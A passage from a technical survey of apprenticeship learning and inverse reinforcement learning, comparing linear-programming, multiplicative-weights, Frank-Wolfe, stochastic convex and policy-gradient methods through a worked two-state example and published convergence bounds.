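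The program uses only the expert's $n$ expected costs, so a recording that never visits some states is less of a problem than in reward inference. These costs usually have to be estimated, and if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the guarantee weakens by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the normalised cost of each trajectory lies between $-1$ and 1, then by a standard concentration bound about $2\ln(2n/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories give that accuracy with probability $1-\delta$. An accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 trajectories for two basis costs and 6,300 for 64.

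### Where the improvement comes from

The apprentice can do better than the expert because the weights are nonnegative, so time in A and moves can only raise the cost or leave it unchanged. If the expert likes moving, the true cost is outside the class, and the policy "move once, then stay" makes half as many moves as the expert would want.

For such cases, Syed and Schapire advise including both a basis cost and its negative whenever the cost's sign is in doubt. The learner can then only imitate the expert, as it does when Ho and colleagues allow weights of either sign. In the two-state problem, only the expert's own policy then reaches a gap of zero.

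Syed and Schapire tested this in a simple driving simulator whose features treated speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and go off the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches the expert's features, reproduced both figures. Syed and Schapire's method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. But it produced the same results when it had no expert and just minimised the worst-case cost. On these measures, then, its behaviour came from the signs of the features, and the demonstration contributed nothing. With a fast expert who had 1.1 collisions per second, the method kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second, so the demonstration mattered in that case.

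The worst-case objective can also have several optimal policies. If we add a third basis cost to the two-state problem, equal to 1 at every step whatever the agent does, no policy can beat the expert on that cost, so the optimal gap rises to zero. "Move once, then stay" is still optimal, but so is an exact copy of the expert's policy, and the solver may return either.

Syed and colleagues seem to have run into this with LPAL in another driving test. Each of their three experts was optimal for one basis reward and mediocre on the other two, so no apprentice could beat an expert on the reward for which that expert was optimal. When they averaged scores over randomly chosen true weights, the fast expert scored 8.25, LPAL 8.84 and the earlier game-playing method 9.83. The ordering was the same with the other two experts. Both methods have the same worst-case guarantee, and Syed and colleagues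 attribute the difference to LPAL's failure to break ties well. One remedy is to solve a second linear program that holds the gap at its optimum and minimises the average of the basis costs. In the three-cost example, that would rule out the copy.

### The dual program and the cost it finds

The dual of LPAL yields a cost as well as a proof that the policy is optimal. To derive it, multiply each basis-cost inequality by a weight $w_i\ge0$ and each flow equation by $u(s)/(1-\gamma)$, and add them to the objective:

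$$g+\sum_i w_i\Big(\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)c_i(s,a)-J_i(\pi_E)-g\Big)+\sum_s\frac{u(s)}{1-\gamma}\Big((1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\mu(s',a')-\sum_a\mu(s,a)\Big).$$

For any allowed $\mu$ and $g$, the added terms are zero or negative, so the expression never exceeds $g$. Its minimum over all $g$ and all nonnegative $\mu$, with the other constraints dropped, is therefore a lower bound on the optimal gap. The variable $g$ appears with coefficient $1-\sum_i w_i$. Unless that coefficient is zero, the minimum is minus infinity, so the weights must sum to one. For the same reason, the coefficient of each $\mu(s,a)$ must not be negative. What is left is the best lower bound of this kind:

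$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{w,\,u}\quad & \sum_s\nu_0(s)u(s)-\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi_E)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & u(s)\le(1-\gamma)c_w(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)u(s') && \text{for all } s,a,\\
& w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.
\end{aligned}$$

For fixed weights, the largest possible first sum is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve under $c_w$. The second sum is the expert's cost under $c_w$. Solving the dual therefore means finding the cost function in the class under which the expert is closest to optimal, which is a form of IRL. The dual and LPAL have the same optimal value.

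In the two-state example, let $w$ be the weight on time in A. The lowest achievable cost is the smaller of $w$ (always stay) and $1/2$ (move once, then stay), and the expert's cost is $1-w/3$. The lowest cost minus the expert's rises from $-1$ at $w=0$ to $-1/3$ at $w=1/2$ and $-1/6$ at $w=1$. The maximum therefore puts all the weight on time in A, and its value of $-1/6$ matches the gap from LPAL. The corresponding state values are $u(A)=1/2$ and $u(B)=0$. Under these values, moving from A and staying in B have no extra cost, while the other two actions each have an extra cost of $1/4$.

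*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) proves that, in general, any policy that solves LPAL is optimal under the cost given by the dual weights. By complementary slackness, the apprentice can use only actions with no extra cost. Complementary slackness also explains why moves have zero weight. The opponent puts no weight on that cost because the apprentice's gap on moves is $-1/2$, well below the worst case.

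No cost in the class makes constant moving optimal. Time in A is the cost under which this expert comes closest to optimal, which doesn't mean that the expert cares only about time in A. If the expert is optimal for some cost in the class, the optimal gap is zero, and Kamoutsi and colleagues show that the dual solutions are then exactly the costs that make the expert optimal. Junca and Leiva extend this result from weighted averages to any convex cost class, but point out that the dual returns an arbitrary one of these costs.

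The converse of the theorem is false, so a policy that is optimal under the dual cost need not be a good apprentice. Suppose the expert tosses a coin at the start and then either stays in A forever or moves to B and stays there. Its costs are $(3/4, 1/4)$, and it is optimal when both basis costs have weight 1/2. A policy that always stays in A is also optimal under these weights. Given only this cost, a planner could return that policy, which spends 1/4 more of its time in A than the expert does. The occupancy measure from LPAL has a gap of zero, so a learner that needs a safe policy should take the policy from LPAL rather than plan again from the cost.

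### Reaching the same optimum by repeated planning

The older methods solve an ordinary planning problem with a known reward in each round and combine the resulting policies. They suit problems where a fast planner is available.

Abbeel and Ng try to match the expert's feature expectations. In their projection method, the learner starts with any policy and repeats three steps:

1. Subtract the learner's current feature expectations from the expert's and use the difference as reward weights.
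2. Find an optimal policy for that reward.
3. Mix this policy into the current one in the proportion that brings the feature expectations closest to the expert's.

Mixing here means choosing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout. Abbeel and Ng also give a version that solves a quadratic program in each round to find the reward weights, but the simpler projection method converged slightly faster on a 128 by 128 grid.

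Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised the projection method as a case of the much older Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set. In each round, the algorithm replaces the function with a linear approximation at the current point, finds the point in the set that minimises this approximation, and steps towards it. Here the function is half the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, and the set contains the feature expectations of every policy, including mixed ones. The corners of the set are feature expectations of deterministic policies. Minimising a linear function over this set is a planning problem, so the algorithm never has to list the corners. Since the function and the set are both convex, every local minimum is a global one.

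The coin-tossing expert shows why the method can be slow. If the features are the two basis costs and the algorithm starts from "always move", at $(2/3, 1)$, the first round mixes in "always stay" with probability 0.7. After that, the planner alternates between "move once, then stay" and "always stay", the two policies the expert mixes. The correct mixture doesn't include "always move", but the algorithm can only reduce that policy's probability by mixing in others, and after five rounds it is still 15%.

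Zahavy and colleagues therefore add "away steps", which directly reduce the probability of a policy that worsens the match. The table compares the distance to the expert's features with and without away steps.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe | 0.158 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| With away steps | 0.158 | 0.112 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.037 |

Syed and Schapire's method, multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning (MWAL), plays the game in rounds. It starts with equal weights on the basis costs. In each round it finds the best policy for the weighted cost, then shifts weight towards the costs on which that policy does badly relative to the expert. The final policy is a mixture that gives each round's policy equal probability.

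When the expert always moves, "always stay" and "move once, then stay" tie in the first round. If the planner returns the worse policy, "always stay", the weight on time in A rises above 1/2, and "move once, then stay" is the best reply in every later round. After $T$ rounds the mixture has a gap of $-1/6+1/(2T)$, because it still includes the first policy.

The rates below bound the worst-case number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Normalising the costs removes the factors of $1-\gamma$ in the original theorems. $C$ is the facial distance, a constant that measures how far each face of the set is from the corners outside it.

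| Method | Objective | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, Abbeel and Ng's analysis | Match the expert's features | $O\big((n/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\varepsilon)\big)$ |
| Projection, analysed as Frank-Wolfe | Match the expert's features | $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Frank-Wolfe with away steps | Match the expert's features | $O\big((n/C^2)\log(n/\varepsilon)\big)$ |
| MWAL | Smallest worst-case gap | $O\big((\log n)/\varepsilon^2\big)$ |

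The number of rounds depends least on the number of basis costs with MWAL, and least on the accuracy with away steps. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ limit that Zahavy and colleagues give for methods like MWAL describes the worst case, and in the two-state example the error falls as $1/T$. The constants are also large. For 64 basis costs and an error of 0.1, Syed and Schapire's theorem requires about 17,000 rounds.

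The guarantee for away steps depends on $C$, which Zahavy and colleagues can't yet bound in terms of the MDP. In the two-state problem the set is a triangle and $C$ is its shortest height, about 0.32. The theorem then guarantees only a 1.1% reduction in the squared distance per round, although in the table the squared distance roughly halves in each of the last two rounds. In a large problem $C$ could be tiny, which would make the guaranteed reduction tiny too.

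Mixed policies are awkward to use because the agent has to remember which policy it drew. Syed and colleagues avoid this by averaging the occupancy measures and then dividing each state-action entry by its state's total, as before. For the coin-tossing expert, the average puts 1/2 on staying in A, 1/4 on moving from A and 1/4 on staying in B. The equivalent stationary policy therefore leaves A with probability 1/3 at each step. Averaging the action probabilities directly would make this probability 1/2, and the resulting policy would have the wrong costs.

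When the linear program fits in memory, LPAL is usually faster than MWAL. Syed and colleagues timed both on grids until the apprentice reached 95% of the expert's value. On a 48 by 48 grid with 64 basis rewards, LPAL took 8.6 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 35. With 2,304 basis rewards, LPAL took 11 seconds and MWAL took 1,128. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 basis rewards, LPAL took 589 seconds and MWAL took 1,470. The hundredfold advantage over MWAL's fastest version therefore appears only when there are many basis rewards. Each basis reward adds one inequality to the linear program, but MWAL has to evaluate every new policy on all of them.

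### When the planning is inexact

All of these rates assume that the planner solves each round's problem well. Syed and Schapire work out the cost of failing to. On the normalised scale, suppose that each round's policy is within $\varepsilon_P$ of optimal, that the estimates of its features are within $\varepsilon_F$, that cutting the expert's trajectories short adds an error of $\varepsilon_H$, and that the features can represent the true reward to within $\varepsilon_R$ at every state. MWAL can then guarantee a gap no closer to the optimum than

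$$\varepsilon_P+2\varepsilon_F+2\varepsilon_H+2\varepsilon_R,$$

however many rounds it runs. A planner accurate to 0.02 and feature estimates accurate to 0.01 already put this floor at 0.04.

More data reduces sampling error, but the amount needed grows quickly. Zahavy and colleagues analyse a version of Frank-Wolfe that estimates the learner's features from simulated trajectories. It needs no more rounds than the exact version, but the number of trajectories per round grows with the square of the round number. Halving the target distance therefore takes about four times as many rounds and 64 times as many trajectories in total.

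In their experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, they also replaced exact planning with Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. Away steps still converged faster, and the advantage grew as they spent more computation on planning and estimation, so rough planning evidently reduces the gain from a better outer algorithm.

Planning error is harder to handle if the planner can get stuck, because $\varepsilon_P$ is then unknown and may be large. Suppose that in the two-state problem the planner returns "always stay" in every round. MWAL correctly moves the weight towards time in A, but the planner never returns a policy that leaves A. Under that cost, its policy has a value of 1 and the optimum is 1/2, so the planning error is 1/2. The final gap increases by this full amount, from $-1/6$ to 1/3, and the apprentice ends up worse than the expert it could have copied.

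## Handling larger problems while keeping them convex

Gradient methods are the usual way to plan in large problems. When a planner that uses one gets stuck in a local optimum, it is because the problem is non-convex. On a convex problem, a gradient method moves toward the same global optimum as a linear-programming solver.

The reason is an inequality that every smooth convex function $f$ satisfies:

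$$f(y)\ \ge\ f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot(y-x)\quad\text{for all } x,y.$$

The gradient of a convex function at one point therefore limits how low the function can be anywhere else, and if the gradient is zero, no other point is lower. This fails for the curve with two valleys, because the gradient is zero at the bottom of the shallow valley but the other valley is deeper.

Gradient methods can handle larger problems, but their solutions are less precise. If the slope never exceeds $G$ and the search starts at distance $R$ from the optimum, then after $T$ steps of a suitable size, the objective at the average point is within $RG/\sqrt T$ of its optimal value. One more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many steps. This is worthwhile when each step takes little computation and the linear program doesn't fit in memory. Each of the methods below keeps its problem convex but has some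 other drawback.

### Sampling the gradients

Kamoutsi and colleagues start from LPAL and replace its flow constraints with fines. Let $d_{w,u}(s,a)$ be the extra cost of an action, as defined earlier, under the weighted cost $c_w$ and state values $u$. The program becomes

$$\min_{\mu}\;\max_{w,\,u}\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,d_{w,u}(s,a).$$

The learner chooses $\mu$, which now only has to be nonnegative and sum to one. An opponent chooses the weights $w$ and a value $u(s)$ between $-1$ and 1 for each state. If $\mu$ violates the flow constraint in some state, the opponent can raise the objective by changing that state's value, so the learner gains nothing from the violation.

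For the two-state expert who always moves, the solution is the same as LPAL's. The apprentice's actions have no extra cost, and the expert spends a third of its time on an action with an extra cost of 1/4, so the objective is $-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14/0.5=-1/6$.

The objective is linear in $\mu$ for fixed $w$ and $u$, and linear in $w$ and $u$ for fixed $\mu$. Both players can therefore follow gradients to a global solution if the method averages the iterates. The individual iterates may circle the solution without getting closer.

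Kamoutsi and colleagues use stochastic mirror descent. To update a list of probabilities, mirror descent multiplies each entry by $e^{-\eta g}$, where $g$ is the entry's gradient and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the list to sum to one. MWAL updates its weights in much the same way. "Stochastic" means that the method estimates the gradients from samples. With one entry of $\mu$ per state-action pair, each iteration works as follows:

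1. Pick a pair $(s,a)$ at random and ask a simulator for the next state $s'$. The number $(1-\gamma)c_w(s,a)+\gamma u(s')-u(s)$ estimates the pair's extra cost. The higher it is, the more $\mu(s,a)$ shrinks.
2. Draw a starting state and a pair from $\mu$, simulate one step, and estimate how badly $\mu$ violates the flow constraints. Change $u$ to increase the fine.
3. Draw another pair from $\mu$ and compare its basis costs with the expert's averages. Raise the weights of the costs on which the learner looks worse.

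The estimates are noisy but correct on average, and no step involves planning. However, the method requires a simulator that can start from any state and action. For example, a driving simulator can start with a car in the middle of a skid, but nobody can repeatedly do this with a real car.

### Features in place of states

So far $\mu$ still has one entry per state-action pair and $u$ one per state. Kamoutsi and colleagues replace them with weighted sums,

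$$\mu=\sum_j\theta_j\phi_j,\qquad u=\sum_k\lambda_k\psi_k,$$

where each $\phi_j$ is a fixed distribution over state-action pairs and each $\psi_k$ is a fixed function of the state. The method learns only $\theta$ and $\lambda$. Since both sums are linear, the problem stays convex.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_E)\ \le\ g^*+\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}.$$

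Here $g^*$ is the optimal gap and $\varepsilon$ is the error left by sampling and by stopping after finitely many steps. For small $\varepsilon$, the number of iterations grows as $n_\mu\beta^2\log(1/\delta)/\big((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2\big)$, where $n_\mu$ is the number of distributions $\phi_j$ and $\beta$, which is at least 2, is an upper bound on the size of $u$. The number of states doesn't appear in this expression, but the discount factor has a large effect, since at $\gamma=0.99$ the term $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000.

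More computation cannot reduce the last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, which comes from the features. Suppose the expert in the two-state problem always moves, and the only distributions available are the occupancy measures of "always stay" and "always move". Neither distribution includes staying in B, so no mixture can represent "move once, then stay". The best mixture copies the expert, so the global optimum over these mixtures has a gap of zero, whereas the global optimum of the full problem has a gap of $-1/6$.

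Poor value features, by contrast, can let the learner choose a distribution that no policy produces. Suppose $\mu$ is unrestricted but the only value feature is a constant. The opponent can then penalize the learner only for the sum of the flow-constraint violations, which is zero for every distribution. The learner puts all the probability on staying in B and appears to have a gap of $-2/3$, even though every policy spends at least half its time in A. The solution also doesn't determine what to do in A. If the extracted policy stays there, its real gap is $1/3$, which is worse than copying the expert.

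Kamoutsi and colleagues bound the approximation error by

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\beta\,\min_{\theta'}\|\mu_{\theta'}-\mu_A\|_1+\min_{\lambda'}\|u_{\lambda'}-V\|_\infty\Big),$$

where $\mu_A$ is the best apprentice's occupancy measure and $V$ is the value function of the extracted policy under its worst basis cost. Nobody knows in advance which policy the method will extract, so the value features have to suit bad policies as well as good ones. Under a further condition on the value features, it is enough for them to represent the value function of the optimal apprentice.

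The bound is also very loose. In the example with two occupancy measures, the first term alone gives 8 (with $\beta=2$), although the actual loss is 1/6. At $\gamma=0.99$, a mismatch of just 0.01 in the occupancy measure gives 4, even though no two policies can differ by more than 2, because costs lie between $-1$ and $1$. The formula shows which features matter, but it probably can't certify a policy in practice.

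Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest using the occupancy measures of heuristic policies or of easily obtained, suboptimal experts as the distributions $\phi_j$. The method can then do no better than the best mixture of these policies. They tested it on a small tabular problem, so the claim that it can handle large ones rests on the theory.

*Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) uses a simpler method with no opponent. It allows every weight on the basis costs to lie between $-1$ and 1, which turns the apprenticeship gap into the sum of absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. The method adds a fixed penalty for negative entries and for violations of the flow constraints, then minimises the total by stochastic subgradient descent, which uses a subgradient in place of the gradient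 at the kinks of an absolute value. Each step samples one state-action pair and one state, but it also needs the probabilities of all transitions into the sampled state, which a simulator that only runs forwards doesn't provide.

### Adding a guess at the cost

The methods above need a list of basis costs. Junca and Leiva instead let the cost of each state-action pair take any value between $-1$ and 1. Their relaxed program includes a penalty $\alpha\|c-\hat c\|^2$ for deviating from the prior guess $\hat c$. They rewrite this program in the same min-max form and also solve it by stochastic mirror descent. Each step lowers the cost of a pair that the expert visited, raises the cost of one that the learner visited, and moves one randomly chosen cost towards its prior guess. The method needs a simulator and a way to draw pairs from the expert's occupancy measure.

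The penalty keeps the problem convex but makes it harder to solve. With $m$ states and $k$ actions, the number of iterations needed for an expected error of $\varepsilon$ grows as the larger of

$$\frac{\alpha^2m^3k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{mk\log(mk)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

On the 256 by 256 grid with five actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first expression is about $7\times10^{17}$ at $\alpha=1$, and the second is about $4\times10^8$. So without features, the method is suited to problems of moderate size.

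Junca and Leiva tested it on a shop that can hold up to 15 units of stock. The expert had planned with the wrong costs, mainly a holding cost that was far too high, so it kept too little stock. With $\alpha=0.1$, the results were as follows.

| | Ordering cost | Holding cost | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values the expert planned with | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
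| Learned values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The apprentice's policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels. The learned costs were only slightly closer to the truth than the guess was, and the holding cost moved away from its true value, towards the expert's mistake. When Junca and Leiva used an optimal expert, the error in the learned cost grew as they made the guess worse.

They also gave the method the true cost as its guess and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5. As expected, the learned cost moved towards the true cost as $\alpha$ rose. The policy hardly changed, and it beat the suboptimal expert throughout. This is surprising at $\alpha=0$, where the exact solution is a copy of the expert because the class contains the negative of every cost. Any improvement there presumably comes from stopping the algorithm before it converges.

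On a windy grid, the guess contained half the obstacles and half the goals, with zeros elsewhere. Moderate values of $\alpha$ produced a cost map closer to the true one, while the policies at $\alpha=0.001$ and $0.005$ closely resembled the policy at $\alpha=0$. If $\alpha$ was too large, the learned cost could miss obstacles that were absent from the guess. Junca and Leiva have no rule for choosing $\alpha$.

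### Working from recordings alone

Sometimes there is no simulator, only a fixed set of recordings. For this case, Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, return a whole set of rewards. Let $\hat\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency of a pair in the expert's recordings and $\hat\mu(s,a,s')$ the frequency with which $s'$ follows it. In one version of their program, a reward $r$ with values between $-1$ and 1 belongs to the set if some list of state values $V$, without the factor $1-\gamma$, satisfies

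$$\begin{aligned}
&\hat\mu(s,a)V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat\mu(s,a,s')V(s')\ \ge\ \hat\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,a,\\
&(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V(s)+\epsilon_x\max_s|V(s)|-\sum_{s,a}\hat\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ \le\ \epsilon_g.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line makes $V$ an upper bound on what an agent could earn using the recorded transitions. The second requires the expert to come within $\epsilon_g$ of that bound, with $\epsilon_x$ allowing for errors in the estimated frequencies. Every condition is linear in $r$ and $V$ (after the usual rewriting of the maximum), so the set is convex. This makes it easy to search the set for a reward with some further property, or to add other evidence. For example, a person's preference for one trajectory over another adds one more linear inequality.

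However, the recordings have to cover the alternatives. For a pair that the expert never visits, the first line reduces to $0\ge0$. The two-state expert who moves once and then stays in B leaves records of only two pairs. With accurate frequencies and $\epsilon_g$ at least twice $\epsilon_x$, every reward on those two pairs belongs to the set, including $-1$ on both. The method gives unrecorded pairs a reward of zero, so with $-1$ on both recorded pairs, the expert scores $-1$ and an agent that stays in A forever scores 0.

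Kim and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expert is nearly optimal among policies whose occupancy measure is at most $\kappa$ times the expert's. Their definition applies this bound only at state-action pairs the expert visits, so it formally includes "always stay", but the example shows that the guarantee can't hold for such policies. The guarantee must be limited to policies that use only the state-action pairs the expert visits.

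Even then, the guarantee requires a lot of data. Its main error term is about $\kappa\sqrt{2mk\log(2/\delta)/N}$ for $N$ trajectories. On a 16 by 16 grid with five actions, $\kappa=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 94 million trajectories.

The set also always includes the zero reward. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the expert most outperforms a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. In the two-state example, this gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's two actions and 0 for everything else. This reward makes the expert strictly optimal, but it only rewards copying the expert. The method also requires someone to run the random policy and record it.

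### Making the expert's gradient small

Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, avoid planning in a different way. They describe the expert's policy with adjustable parameters $\vartheta$. If the expert is optimal, no small change to these parameters should improve its score. Pirotta and Restelli therefore look for the weights that make the gradient of the score as small as possible:

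$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_i w_i\nabla_\vartheta J_i(\pi_E)\Big\|^2\quad\text{subject to } w_i\ge0,\ \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where $J_i$ is now the expert's score on the $i$-th basis reward. The expert's own trajectories are enough to estimate each gradient. The objective is a convex quadratic in $w$, and in the usual case linear algebra gives the answer directly. On a control problem with five dimensions and 1,000 trajectories, the direct version took about 1.7 seconds and the iterative versions took between 257 and 3,613.

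The convexity depends on the reward being linear in its weights. A reward that is only convex in its parameters is not enough, although Pirotta and Restelli claim it is. For example, in a single choice between an action with reward $\omega^2$ and one with reward 1, the gradient with respect to the probability of the first action is $\omega^2-1$. Its size is zero at $\omega=-1$ and $\omega=1$ but rises to 1 at $\omega=0$, so it is not convex. Neural-network rewards therefore need a separate argument.

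Even with linear rewards, a small gradient is weak evidence that the expert is optimal. Suppose the two-state expert wants to leave A but fails to move 5% of the time, and always stays in B once there. Let the policy have one parameter $\vartheta$, so that the expert leaves A with probability $p=\sigma(\vartheta)=0.95$. Time in A, $1/(1+p)$, and the number of moves, $p/(1+p)$, always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel exactly when their weights are equal. The method returns equal weights because they make the gradient zero, but under them every value of $p$ is equally good. Under the true cost, time in A, the gradient is small but not zero, with size 0.0125. An expert who leaves A with probability 0.01 has an even smaller gradient under that cost, about 0.0097, although its policy is close to the worst possible.

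Pirotta and Restelli do bound the error in the weights when the expert is exactly optimal for some choice of weights. If each estimated gradient is within $\bar\varepsilon$ of the truth, the distance between the learned and true weights is at most

$$\sqrt{2\Big(1-\sqrt{1-(\bar\varepsilon/\bar\rho)^2}\Big)},$$

where $\bar\rho$ measures how widely the estimated gradients spread out. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\bar\rho$, the bound is about 0.1. If it is half of $\bar\rho$, the bound is 0.52, and once the two are equal the bound is $\sqrt2$, the largest distance possible. Gradients that point in similar directions therefore need very accurate estimates.

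When only recordings are available, the method must first fit the expert's policy, and errors in that fit carry over to the weights. Pirotta and Restelli tried this on the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their method beat four alternatives with very few samples but ranked in the middle with more. Its rewards favoured a slow approach to the goal, so the car took slightly longer to arrive.

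## Using gradient methods, and how they get stuck

The convex methods need someone to choose basis costs, features or reference policies in advance. When nobody knows which to choose, the usual alternative is a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, often the weights of a neural network, which the learner changes a little at a time. This works on problems far too large for a linear program, but the optimization is no longer convex and can have local optima even with a single parameter.

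Suppose a learner moves twice, left or right, and goes right with the same probability $p$ both times. Two rights pay 1, two lefts pay 0.8, and one of each pays nothing. The expected payoff is

$$J(p)=p^2+0.8(1-p)^2.$$

The slope of the payoff, $3.6p-1.6$, is negative below $p=0.444$ and positive above it. A learner that follows the slope uphill from a start above 0.444 reaches $p=1$ and a payoff of 1. If it starts below 0.444, it reaches $p=0$ and stays there with a payoff of 0.8.

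Now suppose the learner ignores the payoff and imitates an expert who always goes right. The learner's state is the start, "after a right" or "after a left", and each of the two moves has weight 1/2 in the occupancy measure. The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. The expert uses only two state-action pairs, going right at the start and going right after a right. The learner's weight is lower than the expert's by $\tfrac12(1-p)$ on the first pair and $\tfrac12(1-p^2)$ on the second. The learner puts this missing weight on pairs the expert never uses, so the mismatch is twice the total shortfall, or $2-p-p^2$.

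| $p$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.444 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Mismatch with the expert | 2 | 1.76 | 1.36 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0 |

The mismatch keeps falling as $p$ rises to 1, so gradient methods no longer get stuck. Moving right once earns no reward, but it brings the learner closer to the expert.

The improvement depends on the cost class. The mismatch is the apprenticeship gap when the class allows each state-action pair any cost between $-1$ and 1. If the class contains only the true cost, which is the negative of the payoff, the gap is $1-J(p)$, and the learner can again get stuck at $p=0$, with a gap of 0.2.

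### Improving the policy against the worst cost

Ho and colleagues minimise the apprenticeship gap by following its gradient. Their simpler algorithm, IM-REINFORCE, needs recordings of the expert and an environment in which the learner can act, but no transition probabilities. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Find the cost in the class that makes the learner look worst beside the expert.
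3. Hold that cost fixed and estimate how the learner's expected cost changes with each parameter.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the cost.

Step 2 takes almost no computation. If the weights on the basis costs can have either sign and a total length of at most 1, the worst weights point from the expert's feature expectations to the learner's:

$$w=\frac{f(\pi_\theta)-f(\pi_E)}{\|f(\pi_\theta)-f(\pi_E)\|}.$$

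If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the worst cost is a single basis cost, as in LPAL.

Step 3 uses the standard policy gradient formula,

$$\nabla_\theta J_c(\pi_\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the discounted cost that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The learner estimates it by adding up the costs along its own recordings. Actions with higher costs than the alternatives become less likely.

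In the left-right problem, the features can be the frequencies of two rights and of two lefts. At $p=0.3$ they are 0.09 and 0.49 for the learner, and 1 and 0 for the expert. The worst cost is then $-0.88$ for two rights and $0.47$ for two lefts. Under this cost, raising $p$ lowers the learner's expected cost, so the learner moves towards the expert. If it had followed the payoff from the same starting point, it would have moved away.

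Step 3 can hold the cost fixed because the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function that attains it. This holds only if the worst cost is unique, and it often isn't at the solution. In the two-state problem, a learner that leaves A with probability $p$ and then stays in B matches the coin-tossing expert at $p=1/3$, where the gap is zero. The gradient there is still $-0.56$ for time in A and $0.56$ for moves. With a fixed step size, the learner therefore keeps jumping back and forth around $1/3$, and the steps have to shrink for it to settle.

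### Limiting the size of each step

Gradients estimated from recordings are very noisy. Ho and colleagues warn that IM-REINFORCE can be very slow, or can diverge if the steps are reasonably large. Their other algorithm, IM-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one iteration. Starting from the current policy $\pi_0$, it solves

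$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\Big[J_c(\pi_0)-J_c(\pi_E)+\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-1\Big)Q_c(s,a)\Big]$$

subject to a limit $\Delta$ on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_\theta$. The KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and the average is over the states that $\pi_0$ visits. With a limit of 0.01, a learner at $p=0.3$ can go no further than about $p=0.37$ in one iteration.

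The sum estimates how the cost would change under the new policy. It reweights the actions in the old recordings by how much more or less often the new policy would take them. The estimate doesn't account for the different states the new policy would visit, so the new policy has to stay close to the old one. The worst cost also changes as $\theta$ changes within an iteration. A similar formula gives the new cost from the same recordings, so the learner doesn't need to act in the environment again.

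Ho and colleagues derive this problem from an upper bound on the gap. If the learner minimised the bound exactly, the gap could never increase. But the bound includes a penalty equal to the largest KL divergence at any state multiplied by $4C_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $C_{\max}=1$, the multiplier is about 4 million, although no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100, so the learner would hardly change its policy. Ho and colleagues therefore use the average divergence and a fixed limit, as TRPO does, and lose the guarantee that the gap never increases.

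Limiting the step size also doesn't prevent a learner from getting stuck at local optima. A learner that starts at $p=0.3$ and follows the payoff gradient still ends at $p=0$, just more steadily.

### Neural-network costs

A learner can match an expert on every basis cost and still behave quite differently. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the basis costs with a neural network.

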